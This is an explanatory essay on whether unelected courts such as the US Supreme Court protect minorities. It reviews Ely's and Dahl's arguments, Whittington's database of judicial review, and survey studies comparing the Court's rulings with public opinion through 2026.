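# Do Unelected Courts Protect Minorities and Rights? The Evidence, and What It Implies for AI

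## What is being claimed when courts are called protectors of minorities?

Judicial review is the power of a court to refuse to apply a law because it conflicts with the constitution. In the United States and many other democracies, the judges who hold this power at the national level never stand for election. Defenders of the arrangement often treat this as its main strength, because judges who don't need votes can stop a majority from mistreating an unpopular group when elected politicians might go along with it. This is a claim about how judges behave and what their rulings lead to, so evidence can count for or against it. Whether such a power is legitimate in a democracy is a separate question with its own large literature.

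The dispute over child labor shows how the power to strike down laws works. In 1916 Congress passed a law against child labor, using its constitutional power to regulate trade between the states. In 1918 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this power did not reach that far, and struck down the law. Congress then tried using its power to tax, and in 1922 the Court struck down that law too. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment. Some state legislatures quickly approved it, but resistance grew in the others and it failed. Congress passed a new law in 1938, and in 1941 a Court with mostly new members upheld it. *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, describes this quarter-century dispute as the most effective battle the Court ever waged against the country's legislators.

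Part of the reason it lasted so long is entrenchment. An entrenched rule is one that an ordinary majority cannot repeal. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so a constitutional ruling by five judges can outlast a good deal of public anger. The child labor cases turned on what Congress had the power to do, but the same machinery guards individual rights. A constitution lists freedom of speech, say, or equal treatment by the law, and courts set aside statutes that conflict with the list. (Some countries give judges less. British courts can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but Parliament may leave it in force.)

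The other part is tenure. American federal judges hold office for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve a single term of twelve years. In both systems, voters cannot vote out a judge who angers them. Many American states elect their judges, so the argument for insulated judges does not apply to them.

### From a footnote to a theory

The best-known statement of the protective claim is the fourth footnote of *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", skimmed milk mixed with a fat other than milk fat, across state lines. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that courts should presume ordinary commercial regulation to be constitutional if it has any conceivable rational basis. In the footnote, he listed three kinds of law that judges might have to trust less: laws that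 appear on their face to violate a specific prohibition in the Constitution; laws that restrict voting, speech or political organizing, which are the normal means of getting bad laws repealed; and laws that target religious, national or racial minorities. He suggested that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities may be a special condition" that curtails the ordinary politics on which minorities rely for protection. Members of a discrete group are easy to pick out, and an insular group keeps largely to itself.

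The famous footnote had little formal backing. Stone wrote that the Court did not need to settle any of these points, and only four of the nine justices supported the part of the opinion containing the footnote. Two took no part in the case, one dissented, one agreed only with the result, and Hugo Black declined to join that part.

The timing explains much of the footnote's appeal. According to the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985), the Court had given in to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal only a year earlier, after two generations of defending property and free contract against regulation. It needed another reason to check legislatures, and Stone's footnote offered one that democrats could accept. Suppose a state keeps black citizens from voting and its all-white legislature then passes a segregation law. A court can strike the law down on the ground that an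 open political process would never have produced it, without claiming to know better than the people.

John Hart Ely built the footnote into a general theory, most fully in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*. In an earlier article, *Toward a Representation-Reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, Ely (1978) argued that elections protect most people reasonably well, because a mistreated majority can vote its representatives out, but give minorities no comparable protection. A representative may even gain votes by treating a small group badly if his coalition can win without that group. The American founders had two safeguards against this: a list of things government may not do to anyone, and a country so large and varied that no single faction could dominate it. Ely thought both had fallen short, and he considered the history of black Americans sufficient proof.

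Ely concluded that judges should behave like a referee, who steps in when one side is gaining an unfair advantage, not when the wrong side has scored. He thought they should intervene when those in power block the means by which voters could remove them, or when a majority systematically advantages itself at the expense of a minority whose support it does not need. Ely argued that elected politicians are the last people to trust to spot either problem, while appointed judges are "comparative outsiders" who hardly need to worry about keeping their jobs. He did not credit judges with moral insight. If anything, he thought their position cuts them off from the values of ordinary people.

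James Madison, whom Ely quotes at length, discussed a similar way to protect minorities in *The Federalist* in 1788, which was to set up an authority independent of the majority. He had hereditary and self-appointed rulers in mind, and he called the safeguard precarious because such an authority might just as easily side with the majority or turn on everyone.

### The four links

Ely presented his view of judges as close to self-evident. It is really an empirical guess, as Ryan Doerfler and Samuel Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, point out: insulation from voters helps minorities only if officials left to themselves are less bigoted than the public that elects them. In its strongest form, the claim is that elected majorities will sometimes oppress, and that judges who need no votes will stop them. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

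1. Judges are willing to rule against a majority.
2. Other people obey the rulings, and the rulings change lives.
3. The people helped are the vulnerable.
4. The result is better than it would have been without the court.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a court may make brave rulings that are ignored, or it may have its rulings obeyed but use its authority to benefit employers rather than minorities.

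Judges with life tenure need not fear voters, but they may still be unwilling to protect minorities because they share the voters' prejudices. Doerfler and Moyn cite the legal scholar Girardeau Spann, who argued that job security is no defense against values a judge has already absorbed. Dahl questioned judges' willingness for a different reason, arguing that presidents appoint new justices so often that the Court seldom disagrees for long with the politicians who make the laws.

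Courts also have almost no budget or police force, so they depend on others to carry out their orders. Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) argues that courts can rarely produce significant social reform unless other actors help. David Landau's *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review* (2017) groups this view with other "complement" theories, which hold that judges succeed on rights when politicians or organized citizens back them and mostly fail when they stand alone. This is a problem for Ely, who wanted judges to act where a minority has too few political friends, because the complement view implies that rulings are least likely to work there. Landau himself thinks the relationship between courts and outside support varies by issue, and that a court does the most good where it has enough support to be effective but not so much that its efforts are redundant.

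The political scientist Ran Hirschl argues that elites who fear losing elections move power to courts they expect to share their views. If he is right, vulnerable groups are unlikely to benefit most.

The most careful modern defense of the claim compares a world with the court to one without it. In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Richard Fallon (2008) grants for the sake of argument that judges are no better than legislators at working out what rights people have, but still defends judicial review as a second veto. Federal criminal trials similarly require all twelve jurors to agree before they convict. A simple majority vote might get more verdicts right, but the unanimity rule deliberately favors acquittal because convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. If violating a right is likewise worse than overprotecting it, letting either a legislature or a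 court block a suspect law could be worthwhile even when neither is especially wise.

Fallon calls the case uneasy because it rests on premises he does not try to prove, including that legislatures threaten rights more by acting than by failing to act, and that judges who overprotect rights will do less moral harm than the violations they prevent. American history gives some reason to worry about both. In 1875 Congress guaranteed black citizens equal treatment in places such as inns and theaters and on public transport, and in 1883 the Supreme Court struck the guarantee down. Doerfler and Moyn regard a court's power to stop a majority from doing harm as inseparable from its power to stop the majority from helping. Fallon would have courts hold back when a legislature is conscientiously protecting one fundamental right without plausibly threatening another, but this is only advice to judges,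 and the justices of 1883 did not act that way.

### Why the claim is hard to test

Much of the difficulty starts with the word "minority", since slaveholders were numerically a minority, as were the employers who gained from the child labor ruling. In 1886 the Court extended the Constitution's equal protection guarantee to Chinese immigrants in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, and Doerfler and Moyn trace the recognition of the same right for corporations to a railroad tax case that year. A tally that counts both cases as protection of minorities will look very different from one that counts only *Yick Wo*.

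Stone used the phrase "discrete and insular" to identify the minorities courts should protect, but it may pick out some of the wrong groups. Ackerman argues that once everyone can vote, being discrete and insular is usually an advantage. People who share churches, workplaces and neighborhoods can organize more easily and notice who fails to contribute. A group of the same size scattered across the country lacks both advantages. He expected poor people and victims of sex discrimination to have the stronger claim to protection in future, and he says his argument does not apply where a group is still kept from voting. He also points out that minorities in a democracy are supposed to lose some of the time, so a lost vote is not in itself evidence of oppression.

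"Majority" is hardly easier to define. Dahl observed that for most of the Court's history nobody can say what most Americans thought about a given law, because scientific polling is fairly recent and national elections are a poor guide to people's views on any one policy. Elections show which candidates voters preferred, and in his day only about 40 to 60 percent of adults voted. He settled for using the "law-making majority", meaning the majorities in both houses of Congress together with the president who approved a law. Poll evidence suggested to him that Congress was not markedly out of line with public opinion. This measure is workable, but it can mislead when a law is old and the coalition behind it has dissolved.

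It also covers only federal law, whereas most of the celebrated civil rights rulings of the 1950s and 1960s struck down state laws. When a national court overrules one state, it may be imposing the view of a national majority on a local one. Doerfler and Moyn argue that such cases may show more about the difference between federal and state officials than about the difference between judges and politicians. They acknowledge counterexamples, such as *United States v. Windsor* (2013), in which the Court struck down the Defense of Marriage Act, a federal statute that discriminated against same-sex couples.

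Many Americans more or less equate the protective claim with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools. Yet the Court shared the blame for much of the damage *Brown* undid, since it had approved segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). Doerfler and Moyn answer the heroic cases with a long list of harmful ones. Their list is fair as a rebuttal, but they chose it to make a case, so it is no more representative than a list of good rulings. Both lists also omit what never reached a courtroom, such as oppressive or protective bills that legislators dropped because they expected to lose in court.

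The hardest problem is working out what would have happened without the court or the ruling. Congress passed a sweeping Civil Rights Act ten years after *Brown*, and Doerfler and Moyn find it at least plausible that federal legislation did more against discrimination than the judges had. The effect of striking down a law also depends on how long the law would otherwise have lasted and whether anyone was enforcing it. Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives was already rarely enforced when the Court struck it down in 1965. The child labor ruling is easier to judge. Congress responded with a tax, a proposed amendment and finally a second statute, so it seems safe to say that the original law would have stayed in force if one justice had voted differently in 1918.

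## How often did the US Supreme Court defeat a national majority before 1957?

The child labor fight could have been typical or a freak. To find out, Dahl went through the cases in which the Supreme Court had held a federal law unconstitutional. He counted 78 in the Court's first 167 years, or roughly one every two years, and between them they struck down 86 provisions. Most came from a list that the Library of Congress published in 1936, to which he added two later rulings. Totals vary a little with the counting rule. (The modern Judicial Review of Congress Database's *Acts of Congress Held Unconstitutional in Whole or in Part* includes any case in which the Court refused to apply a federal statute to the dispute in front of it because of a constitutional defect.)

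Dahl reasoned that a ruling can side with a minority against a majority, a majority against a minority, or one minority against another while everyone else is indifferent. A country with a fairly representative legislature doesn't need a special court to help majorities beat minorities. The claim that courts protect minorities is about the first kind of ruling. Because he lacked old polls, Dahl used the law-making majority as a proxy for the national one, so he treated a ruling against any of the 86 provisions as a ruling against the national majority. He admitted that the grounds for doing so were "somewhat uncertain". He left out state laws because few people defended the Court as a protector of national majorities against local interests.

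### The arithmetic of appointments

Even before looking at the cases, Dahl thought it naive to expect the Court to resist much. Presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to make about two appointments in a four-year term and about four in eight years. When the justices split five to four, replacing one opponent is enough to change the result.

The interval between appointments depends on how many seats the Court has and how long justices stay. If nine justices serve an average of T years, nine seats open every T years, or one every T/9 years. An interval of 22 months implies an average tenure of 9 × 22 = 198 months, or sixteen and a half years. This is only approximate, because the number of seats changed several times before 1869. If justices stayed for 27 years, a seat would open every three years, and a one-term president would fill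 little more than one on average.

Luck also matters, because vacancies come at irregular intervals. In Dahl's figures, 21 percent of appointments came less than a year after the previous one and 55 percent within two years, but one gap lasted twelve years, from 1811 to 1823. If vacancies arrived at random at the average rate, about one presidential term in nine would pass without any. Franklin Roosevelt waited four years for his first vacancy, and Dahl put the odds against so long a wait at four to one. Dahl believed that with average luck Roosevelt's battle with the Court would never have happened.

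Turnover brings the Court into line with the national majority only if presidents choose justices who agree with them. Dahl thought they usually did, and that the Senate would not have confirmed a flagrant opponent of its own majority. Most justices had been in public life and had taken public positions on the major questions of the day, so their views were known. But presidents sometimes chose justices who disagreed with them. Woodrow Wilson signed the child labor law of 1916, and James McReynolds, one of his three appointees, was in the five-to-four majority that struck it down.

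Dahl concluded that the Court would seldom block a determined majority on a major policy for more than a few years. He expected it to succeed more often against weak majorities, such as a coalition that had already dissolved or one that didn't care much about the law.

### What happened after the Court said no

To test this, Dahl needed cases in which the coalition behind the law was probably still in power. He kept only the cases decided within four years of the law's passage, which left 38 of the 78. He then sorted them by how much the policy had mattered to the lawmakers, and checked what Congress and the president did next.

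| Response of Congress and the president | Major policy | Minor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the policy result | 17 | 2 |
| Did nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

On major policy, the elected branches got their way in 17 of 23 cases, and they never left the ruling alone. "Reversed" here refers to the practical result. Congress could often reach the same goal another way, and the Court's reading of the Constitution sometimes survived.

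Twelve of the 38 rulings concerned Roosevelt's New Deal. Dahl considered four of these trivial or minor, including rulings on the pay of retired judges and on a veterans' insurance scheme with 29 policies outstanding. In seven others, the Court ruled against major measures on matters such as farming, coal and railroad pensions, but Dahl found that it failed to stop Congress from achieving its objectives in all seven. He put the remaining case, *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), in the "other" row. It struck down Roosevelt's system of "codes of fair competition", which let industry groups write rules for their own trades. The system was due to expire within three weeks, and Dahl judged that Roosevelt and his advisers were relieved to be rid of it.

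Outside the New Deal there were fifteen rulings on major policy, and Congress and the president reversed the result in ten. Four of the reversals took less than a year. In January 1908, for instance, the Court struck down a law that made railroads liable for injuries to their workers, and Congress passed a narrower version that April. The other six rulings led to long fights, but there were really only three fights, because each accounts for two rulings:

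- **Injured dock workers.** The Court struck down workers' compensation for longshoremen and harbor workers in 1920, and a second version in 1924. Congress passed a third in 1927, which the Court upheld in 1932.
- **Income tax.** The Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895. The states ratified an amendment allowing one in 1913, eighteen years later.
- **Child labor.** Twenty-five years passed between the first federal ban and the decision upholding its successor.

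That leaves five unusual cases. Two concerned laws against people who had supported the Confederacy in the Civil War. One law required lawyers in the federal courts to swear that they had never done so. The other barred people from using presidential pardons as evidence in the Court of Claims, according to the Government Publishing Office's official list of invalidated statutes (GPO 2017). Congress changed its own policy in both cases, and Dahl explained that the coalition behind the laws was already breaking up. Two more cases, in 1921, concerned a price control law that lapsed three days after the ruling. In the fifth, the Court exempted stock dividends from income tax, and a year later Congress taxed the actual income from such stock. The two Confederate cases come closest of the five to a lasting victory over Congress, but former supporters of the Confederacy are hardly the vulnerable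 minorities that defenders of judicial review have in mind.

Dahl's numbers are more convincing than his explanation. The Court began to uphold major New Deal laws in the spring of 1937, before Roosevelt's first appointee, Hugo Black, joined it later that year. Roosevelt had appointed five of the nine justices by the end of his second term, which helps explain why the change lasted but not why it began. Epstein, Knight and Martin (2001), in *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*, agree with Dahl that the Court seldom defies elected politicians for long. But while Dahl assumed that justices vote for the policies they sincerely prefer, on their account justices adjust their rulings to what Congress and the president will accept, because they know those politicians can undo their work. If they are right, a minority would gain little from sympathetic justices while the other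 branches were hostile.

### Which rights did the Court defend?

One could object that a good constitutional court should rarely need to intervene in a country that mostly respects basic rights, and that the important question is whether its few interventions were right. Dahl addressed this in a second test by asking whose rights the Court had protected.

Dahl began with the three long fights. He thought they would persuade few people that the Court had been protecting something fundamental, such as a natural right to employ children in mills and mines or to be free of federal income tax.

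Dahl then looked at the rest of the record. By 1957 the Court had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion, the press and assembly. He found nine rulings that might count as protecting other basic liberties, mostly the rights of people accused of crimes. He doubted that these rulings had changed the conditions of liberty in the United States by "more than a hair's breadth".

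Against these he set fifteen cases in which the Court had protected a relatively privileged group at the expense of a weaker one. One was *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Court held that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories and that black Americans could not be citizens. Seven others favored white people over black people. In *United States v. Reese* (1876), for example, the Court threw out penalties for election officials who refused to let qualified citizens vote. Congress had enacted the penalties in 1870 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting. This group also includes the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), which ended the federal guarantee of equal treatment in inns and theaters. The remaining seven favored property holders over wage earners and others. They include *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), in which the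 Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C.

In the voting and civil rights cases, unelected judges removed protections that elected politicians had passed. This is much stronger evidence against the claim that courts protect minorities than the finding that Congress usually wins, since a court could lose to Congress while trying to defend vulnerable people. Critics still build on these cases, and according to the legal scholars Braver and Elinson, an influential group of progressive academics now argues that the Court has consistently been less progressive than Congress and presidents.

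Dahl thought it futile to suppose the Court could have acted much differently, since these cases concerned the basic distribution of privilege in the country. That seems too fatalistic, because Congress and the president had acted differently only a few years before and, according to GPO, two of the nine justices dissented in *Reese*.

### A partner in the ruling coalition

Dahl explained both results by arguing that fairly cohesive alliances dominate national politics for long periods. His examples were the coalitions of Thomas Jefferson and Andrew Jackson, the Republicans after the Civil War, and Roosevelt's New Deal coalition. Each broke with past policy, fought for control, consolidated and eventually broke up. He argued that the Court is part of the dominant alliance and supports its main policies, except in short transitional periods when an old alliance is disintegrating and a new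 one is taking over. The early New Deal fits this exception well, because justices from the Republican era faced a new Democratic coalition.

On this account, the Court's main task is to confer legitimacy. Many Americans accept a disputed policy more readily once the justices have declared it constitutional. Dahl compared the Court's freedom of action to that of a powerful committee chairman in Congress, who cannot defeat the leadership's basic policies but can influence their timing, details and effectiveness. He also thought the Court was most effective when it set limits for officials, agencies and state governments. At its best, he added, it gave legitimacy to the basic rules democracy needs, as well as to the policies of whoever was in power.

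Dahl argued that national policy mostly comes from bargaining among many minorities, not from a contest between a majority and a minority. A law passes when enough of these minorities combine. On this view, a court that strikes down a law helps some of these groups against others, and the losers are not necessarily "the people" in any useful sense.

Dahl wrote three years after *Brown v. Board of Education* and saw that it might be an exception. He suggested that the Court can make policy on its own when political leaders broadly share a norm but cannot turn it into law. Enough of them must sympathize with the ruling to protect the Court from attack, even if they are too few or too poorly placed to pass a statute. In 1954 southern members of Congress could obstruct civil rights bills, so national politicians who disliked segregation had little prospect of legislating against it, and the justices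 could rule against it without defying the whole national leadership.

This is plausible, but it concedes that a court may help a vulnerable group that elections have failed, by acting when a minority of legislators blocks a popular reform. The political scientist Mark Graber went further in 1993, arguing that leading politicians sometimes invite the Court to settle disputes they can't or don't want to settle themselves. Shortell (2017), in *Reinvigorating Regime Politics*, places this argument in a tradition that began with Dahl, and faults Dahl for leaving unclear when the Court will act against lawmakers. He also cites Thomas Keck's complaint that no evidence could disprove some of the tradition's claims. Dahl's account runs some risk of this too, because it can explain the Court's deference as following the alliance and its bold successes as signs that the alliance was divided or quietly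 sympathetic.

### What the count leaves out

Dahl's four-year limit excludes the cases that mattered most to black Americans. Of the fifteen rulings he listed as favoring the privileged, only three fall within the limit, and all three concerned property. Congress had banned slavery from much of the western territory 37 years before *Dred Scott*, and the Civil Rights Act of 1875 was eight years old when the Court struck it down. No new majority had repealed the act's guarantee of equal treatment in inns and theaters, though Dahl could say that the majorities behind both laws no longer existed, as his theory requires. The justices removed the guarantee, and Congress did not pass another until 1964, 81 years later. Dahl's statement that the Court had delayed important policies by "as much as twenty-five years" holds only for laws within the four-year limit.

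Dahl also counted only laws the Court struck down, so his figures leave out oppressive measures that it upheld. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), for example, the Court upheld a conviction under the wartime orders that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress had made it a crime to disobey such orders. Adding cases like this would make the Court's record on minorities look worse.

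However, sorting cases by their importance to lawmakers may hide some real protection. In *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896), the Court held that the government needed a jury trial to sentence Chinese immigrants to hard labor for being in the country unlawfully. Dahl classified the provision as minor, though it was presumably important to the immigrants, and Congress let the ruling stand. The Court prevailed in 12 of Dahl's 15 minor cases, and a legislature may often care little about a rule that ruins the lives of a small group. Dahl's figures are therefore consistent with a modest version of the protective claim, that judges can help unpopular people when the majority doesn't care much. His nine candidates suggest that before 1957 judges seldom did so by striking down federal laws.

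Dahl's result may also be partly circular. He acknowledged that he had to classify some legislation rather arbitrarily, and if he judged a policy to be major partly because Congress fought for it, a high rate of reversal would follow almost automatically. As a partial check, he found that 11 of the 15 major cases outside the New Deal were decided within two years, compared with 2 of the 11 minor ones, as one would expect if lawmakers and litigants had also thought the major cases important.

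Dahl's table treats delay as a kind of defeat for the Court. A child who was ten when the Court struck down the first child labor law in 1918 was thirty when Congress passed its replacement, so the reversal came too late to help that child. Delay can also help people, since a ruling that held up a persecuting law for five years might protect them until a panic had passed, even if Congress won in the end. None of the six rulings that led to long delays did this, since all of them held up taxes or protections for workers.

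### Casper's reply

The political scientist Jonathan Casper argued in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* (1976) that the Court had more influence than Dahl allowed. He questioned Dahl's reading of his own evidence, and added rulings from the years after Dahl's study and kinds of cases that Dahl had left out.

From 1958 to 1974 the Court held federal legislation unconstitutional in 28 cases, or about 1.6 a year, compared with fewer than one every two years in Dahl's period. The subjects also changed, with many of the cases concerning Communists, people stripped of citizenship, criminal defendants or antiwar protesters. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court used the First Amendment to strike down a federal law for the first time. The law, which Congress had passed only three years earlier, required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign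 mail that officials considered communist propaganda. In 1973 the Court struck down a recent amendment that denied food stamps to households of unrelated people, which some of its supporters had aimed at "hippies".

These rulings considerably weaken the result of Dahl's second test, because they suggest that the Court's poor record on basic liberties was specific to a period rather than a fixed feature of unelected courts. They weaken the result of his first test less, because several of the laws against Communists dated from 1950 and the mood that produced them had faded by the mid-1960s. One of Casper's 28 cases also fits Dahl's account. In December 1970 the Court held that Congress could not lower the voting age to eighteen for state elections, and by the following July the states had ratified a constitutional amendment lowering it.

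Casper also pointed to cases in which the Court interpreted a federal law without striking it down. In 1965 and 1970, for example, it read the exemption from military service for religious objectors broadly enough to cover men without conventional religious beliefs. A count of unconstitutional statutes leaves out such rulings, even though they can change who benefits from a law. It also leaves out bills that Congress never passes. Casper suggested that members of Congress may consider likely rulings when they decide what to enact, though he did not try to measure this. In the child labor dispute, for example, Congress did not pass another statute for sixteen years after its second defeat.

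Casper's largest body of evidence came from the states. *The Supreme Court and the Protection of Minority Rights* (Romero 2000) reports that he found the Court much more likely to overturn state and local policies than federal ones. A count limited to federal laws leaves out *Brown*, and a similar count for later years would miss the 1960s rulings on unequal voting districts. The line between federal and local laws can also be arbitrary. Congress acted as the legislature for Washington, D.C., until 1973, so GPO's *State Constitutional and Statutory Provisions and Municipal Ordinances Held Unconstitutional* (2017) treats the District's older statutes as federal. Dahl's count includes the minimum wage law in *Adkins* because Congress passed it for the District, but it leaves out New York's minimum wage for women, which the Court struck down in 1936.

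Counting rulings on state laws might not have improved the Court's record over the whole period before 1957. The University of Texas' *State, and Local Laws Declared Unconstitutional by the U.S. Supreme Court* describes a Court that struck down states' economic regulations until the New Deal, and turned to laws infringing civil liberties and civil rights under Earl Warren, who became chief justice in 1953. Dahl could also reply that overruling a state is different from defeating a national majority, and that he had already said the Court was effective in dealing with the states. That reply works well for segregation, which was the law in only part of the country, but less well for school prayer. In 1962 and 1963 the Court ruled against official prayers and Bible readings in public schools, and most Americans told pollsters they disapproved. A count like Dahl's would have missed this conflict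 because no act of Congress was at issue.

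## Has the US Supreme Court stayed close to the majority since 1957?

Dahl counted only the federal laws that the Court struck down. The political scientist Keith Whittington's later Judicial Review of Congress database is much fuller, adding the laws the Court upheld and those it cut back by reinterpreting them. *Identifying Cases of Judicial Review* (Whittington 2019) traces the standard list of invalidated statutes to the scholar Edward Corwin, who compiled it for Congress in the mid-twentieth century. A government list from 1923 had left out *Dred Scott*. Later editors of Corwin's list dropped some cases in which the Court had refused to apply a law to particular facts but kept others, and nobody had tried to list the challenges that failed.

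Whittington started again from the full text of every Supreme Court decision. He widened his keyword searches until they found every case on the official list and widening them further turned up nothing new, which left about 10,000 cases to read. He kept a case only if the justices ruled on a constitutional objection to an act of Congress. He left out cases in which the Court read a law narrowly but left Congress free to overturn that reading. If the justices used the Constitution to stop a statute from applying, he counted the case as a ruling against Congress, even if they said they were only interpreting the statute.

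This produced 1,308 cases up to the summer of 2018. The Court upheld the law in 963 of them (74 percent), almost three times as often as it struck the law down or limited it (345 cases). Dahl found only 78 rulings against Congress, so the justices have ruled against Congress more often than he knew, even allowing for the sixty extra years.

The 74 percent is not the chance that a law will survive, because litigants choose which laws to challenge, and every hopeless challenge adds to the 963. The database also omits rulings on state laws, including *Brown*, and most rulings on how police, prosecutors and judges treat suspects.

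In *The Supreme Court as a Symbol in the Culture War*, Whittington (2021) concludes that the Court has generally been an ally of whichever coalition held power and has mostly stayed at the margins of national politics. He uses Rosenberg's phrase "hollow hope" to describe the Court for anyone who wants an institution to resist political majorities. In his reading, the justices defended individual rights or limited government only when those causes already had substantial support in the elected branches. He thinks regular appointments keep the Court aligned with political majorities, and that it is safest when it avoids the issues a majority cares about most.

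Whittington modifies Dahl's account, though. The legal scholar Sanford Levinson points out in *Mastering the Cases and Delineating the Role of the Supreme Court* (Levinson 2020) that Whittington treats a governing coalition as a loose group, some of whose members vote for a bill out of party loyalty or in exchange for support on something else. The Court can therefore strike down even a recent law passed by the politicians who chose the justices, provided that few of those politicians feel strongly about it. This account fits the record better than one that assumes a united coalition, but it is about as hard to disprove as Dahl's.

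Whittington also concedes that the Court looks marginal mainly to national leaders. Knowing that the justices usually agreed with Congress would not have comforted southern segregationists in the 1950s, because the Court opposed them on the one policy they cared about. Likewise, one of the 345 rulings may be all the help a small group needs.

### Asking the public to vote on the cases

The database compares the Court with Congress, which is only a stand-in for the public. In *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022) asked people directly how they would decide the issues before the Court. They surveyed 1,500 American adults in April 2010, 2,000 in April 2020 and 2,158 in April 2021 about a total of 32 prominent cases. The questions were about policy, such as whether employers should be able to fire someone for being gay, and left out the legal arguments.

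The researchers then placed respondents and justices on one left–right scale. An ordinary score based on justices' votes cannot do this, for the same reason that one cannot compare two classes that sat different exams. Here both groups answered some of the same questions. The model is

P(person *i* supports the Court's position in case *j*) = Φ(β*ⱼ*x*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*)

where x*ᵢ* is the person's place on the scale, β*ⱼ* is how strongly ideology predicts opinion in that case, and α*ⱼ* sets how much support the position has overall. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If β is 1 and α is 0, for example, someone at 0 has a 50 percent chance of agreeing with the Court and someone at 1 has an 84 percent chance. The model estimates all these quantities together from the pattern of answers. It treats the Court as one more voter, who always sides with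 the majority of justices. The average respondent sits at 0 each year, one unit is one standard deviation of public opinion, and higher numbers are more conservative.

In 2010 and 2020 the Court was almost exactly at the position of the average American. By 2021 it was at 0.73, close to the average Republican and to the right of roughly three quarters of the public. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg in between, which made Brett Kavanaugh the median justice in place of John Roberts. Dropping any single case hardly changed the estimates. But because the researchers reset the scale to the public's average each year, a change in the Court's score could come from movement by either the Court or the public.

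The team has repeated the survey every spring since 2020. According to *When the Supreme Court Diverges from Public Opinion* (CDDRL 2026), a Stanford research center's account of a talk by Malhotra, the Court was still well to the right in 2022, the year it ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*. It moved back toward the middle from 2023, after a public backlash. Over 2021 to 2025 as a whole, it was generally more conservative than the public.

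The closest match came in 2025, when the Court's result agreed with majority opinion in every major ruling the team had asked about. Wake Up To Politics' *The Supreme Court Is The Median Voter* lists the cases. The Court sided with the 77 percent of respondents who wanted parents to be able to withdraw children from school lessons on gender and sexuality, and with the 75 percent who wanted the federal government to be able to regulate guns assembled from kits. The justices tied four to four on whether a public charter school could be religious, which left in place a lower court's ruling that it could not. A 51 to 49 majority of the public agreed with that ruling.

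The Court no longer matched majority opinion in the 2026 survey. FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026) reports that a majority agreed with the Court in only 6 of 14 major cases, and that agreement averaged 48 percent. But the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), taken in late July, found majorities in favor of 11 of 13 rulings from the same term, with average support of about 60 percent.

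Timing is one possible reason for the gap. The first survey came before most of the rulings, while Marquette told people what the Court had decided and asked whether they favored it. Levinson recalls a lecture in which the political scientist James Gibson argued that most rulings will have majority support once they are announced. He reasoned that perhaps 35 percent of people like the result, and another 20 to 25 percent know little about the Constitution and trust the Court. But Marquette's polls from before and after the rulings show little of this effect. In May, Opinion Today (2026) reports, 63 percent wanted the Court to uphold state bans on transgender athletes in girls' and women's teams, and two thirds rejected President Trump's position on birthright citizenship. After the Court ruled in line with both views, 65 percent favored the first ruling and 63 percent favored the second.

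The choice of cases and the wording of the questions probably matter more. FiftyPlusOne notes that over half of the rulings in the first survey had between 40 and 60 percent support, where a slightly different question could turn a minority into a majority. Counting rulings as popular or unpopular therefore exaggerates small differences, and 2025's perfect score is not strong evidence either.

### What closeness means for a minority

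A court that stays close to public opinion may be easier to defend as democratic, but staying close counts against the claim that it protects minorities from the majority. If the justices always ruled as most people wished, they would help only the minorities that most people already wanted to help.

The Court's recent rulings on transgender people roughly fit this pattern. In 2020 it held that federal law forbids employers to fire workers for being gay or transgender. Jessee and colleagues had asked about firing workers for their sexual orientation, and 83 percent of respondents, including 75 percent of Republicans, thought it should be illegal. In June 2025 the Court upheld Tennessee's ban on certain medical treatments for transgender minors, and 64 percent of those polled that year thought states should be able to pass such bans. Supporters of these bans see them as protecting children,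 so the poll cannot settle whether the ruling was right, but it does show that the justices were not resisting a majority. In May 2025 they had let the president begin enforcing a ban on transgender troops (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

The next term brought three more large rulings on minority rights. The poll figures are from the July Marquette Law School Poll.

| Ruling (2026) | Elected officials | Public in favor | Minority |
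|---|---|---|---|
| *Louisiana v. Callais* (voting rights) | Against a state's map; narrowed an act of Congress | 53% | Against Black voters |
| *Trump v. Barbara* (birthright citizenship) | Against the president | 63% | For children of immigrants |
| *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (school sports) | For state legislatures | 65% | Against transgender girls and women |

*Callais* is the hardest to classify. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids racial discrimination in voting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a federal judge found that Louisiana's 2022 congressional map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second Black-majority district. The state drew a new map with one, and opponents challenged it as a racial gerrymander, arguing that the state had sorted voters into districts by race. About a third of Louisianans are Black, and they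 were a majority in two of the new map's six districts, according to PBS Wisconsin's *US Supreme Court ruling voids Black majority congressional district in Louisiana*.

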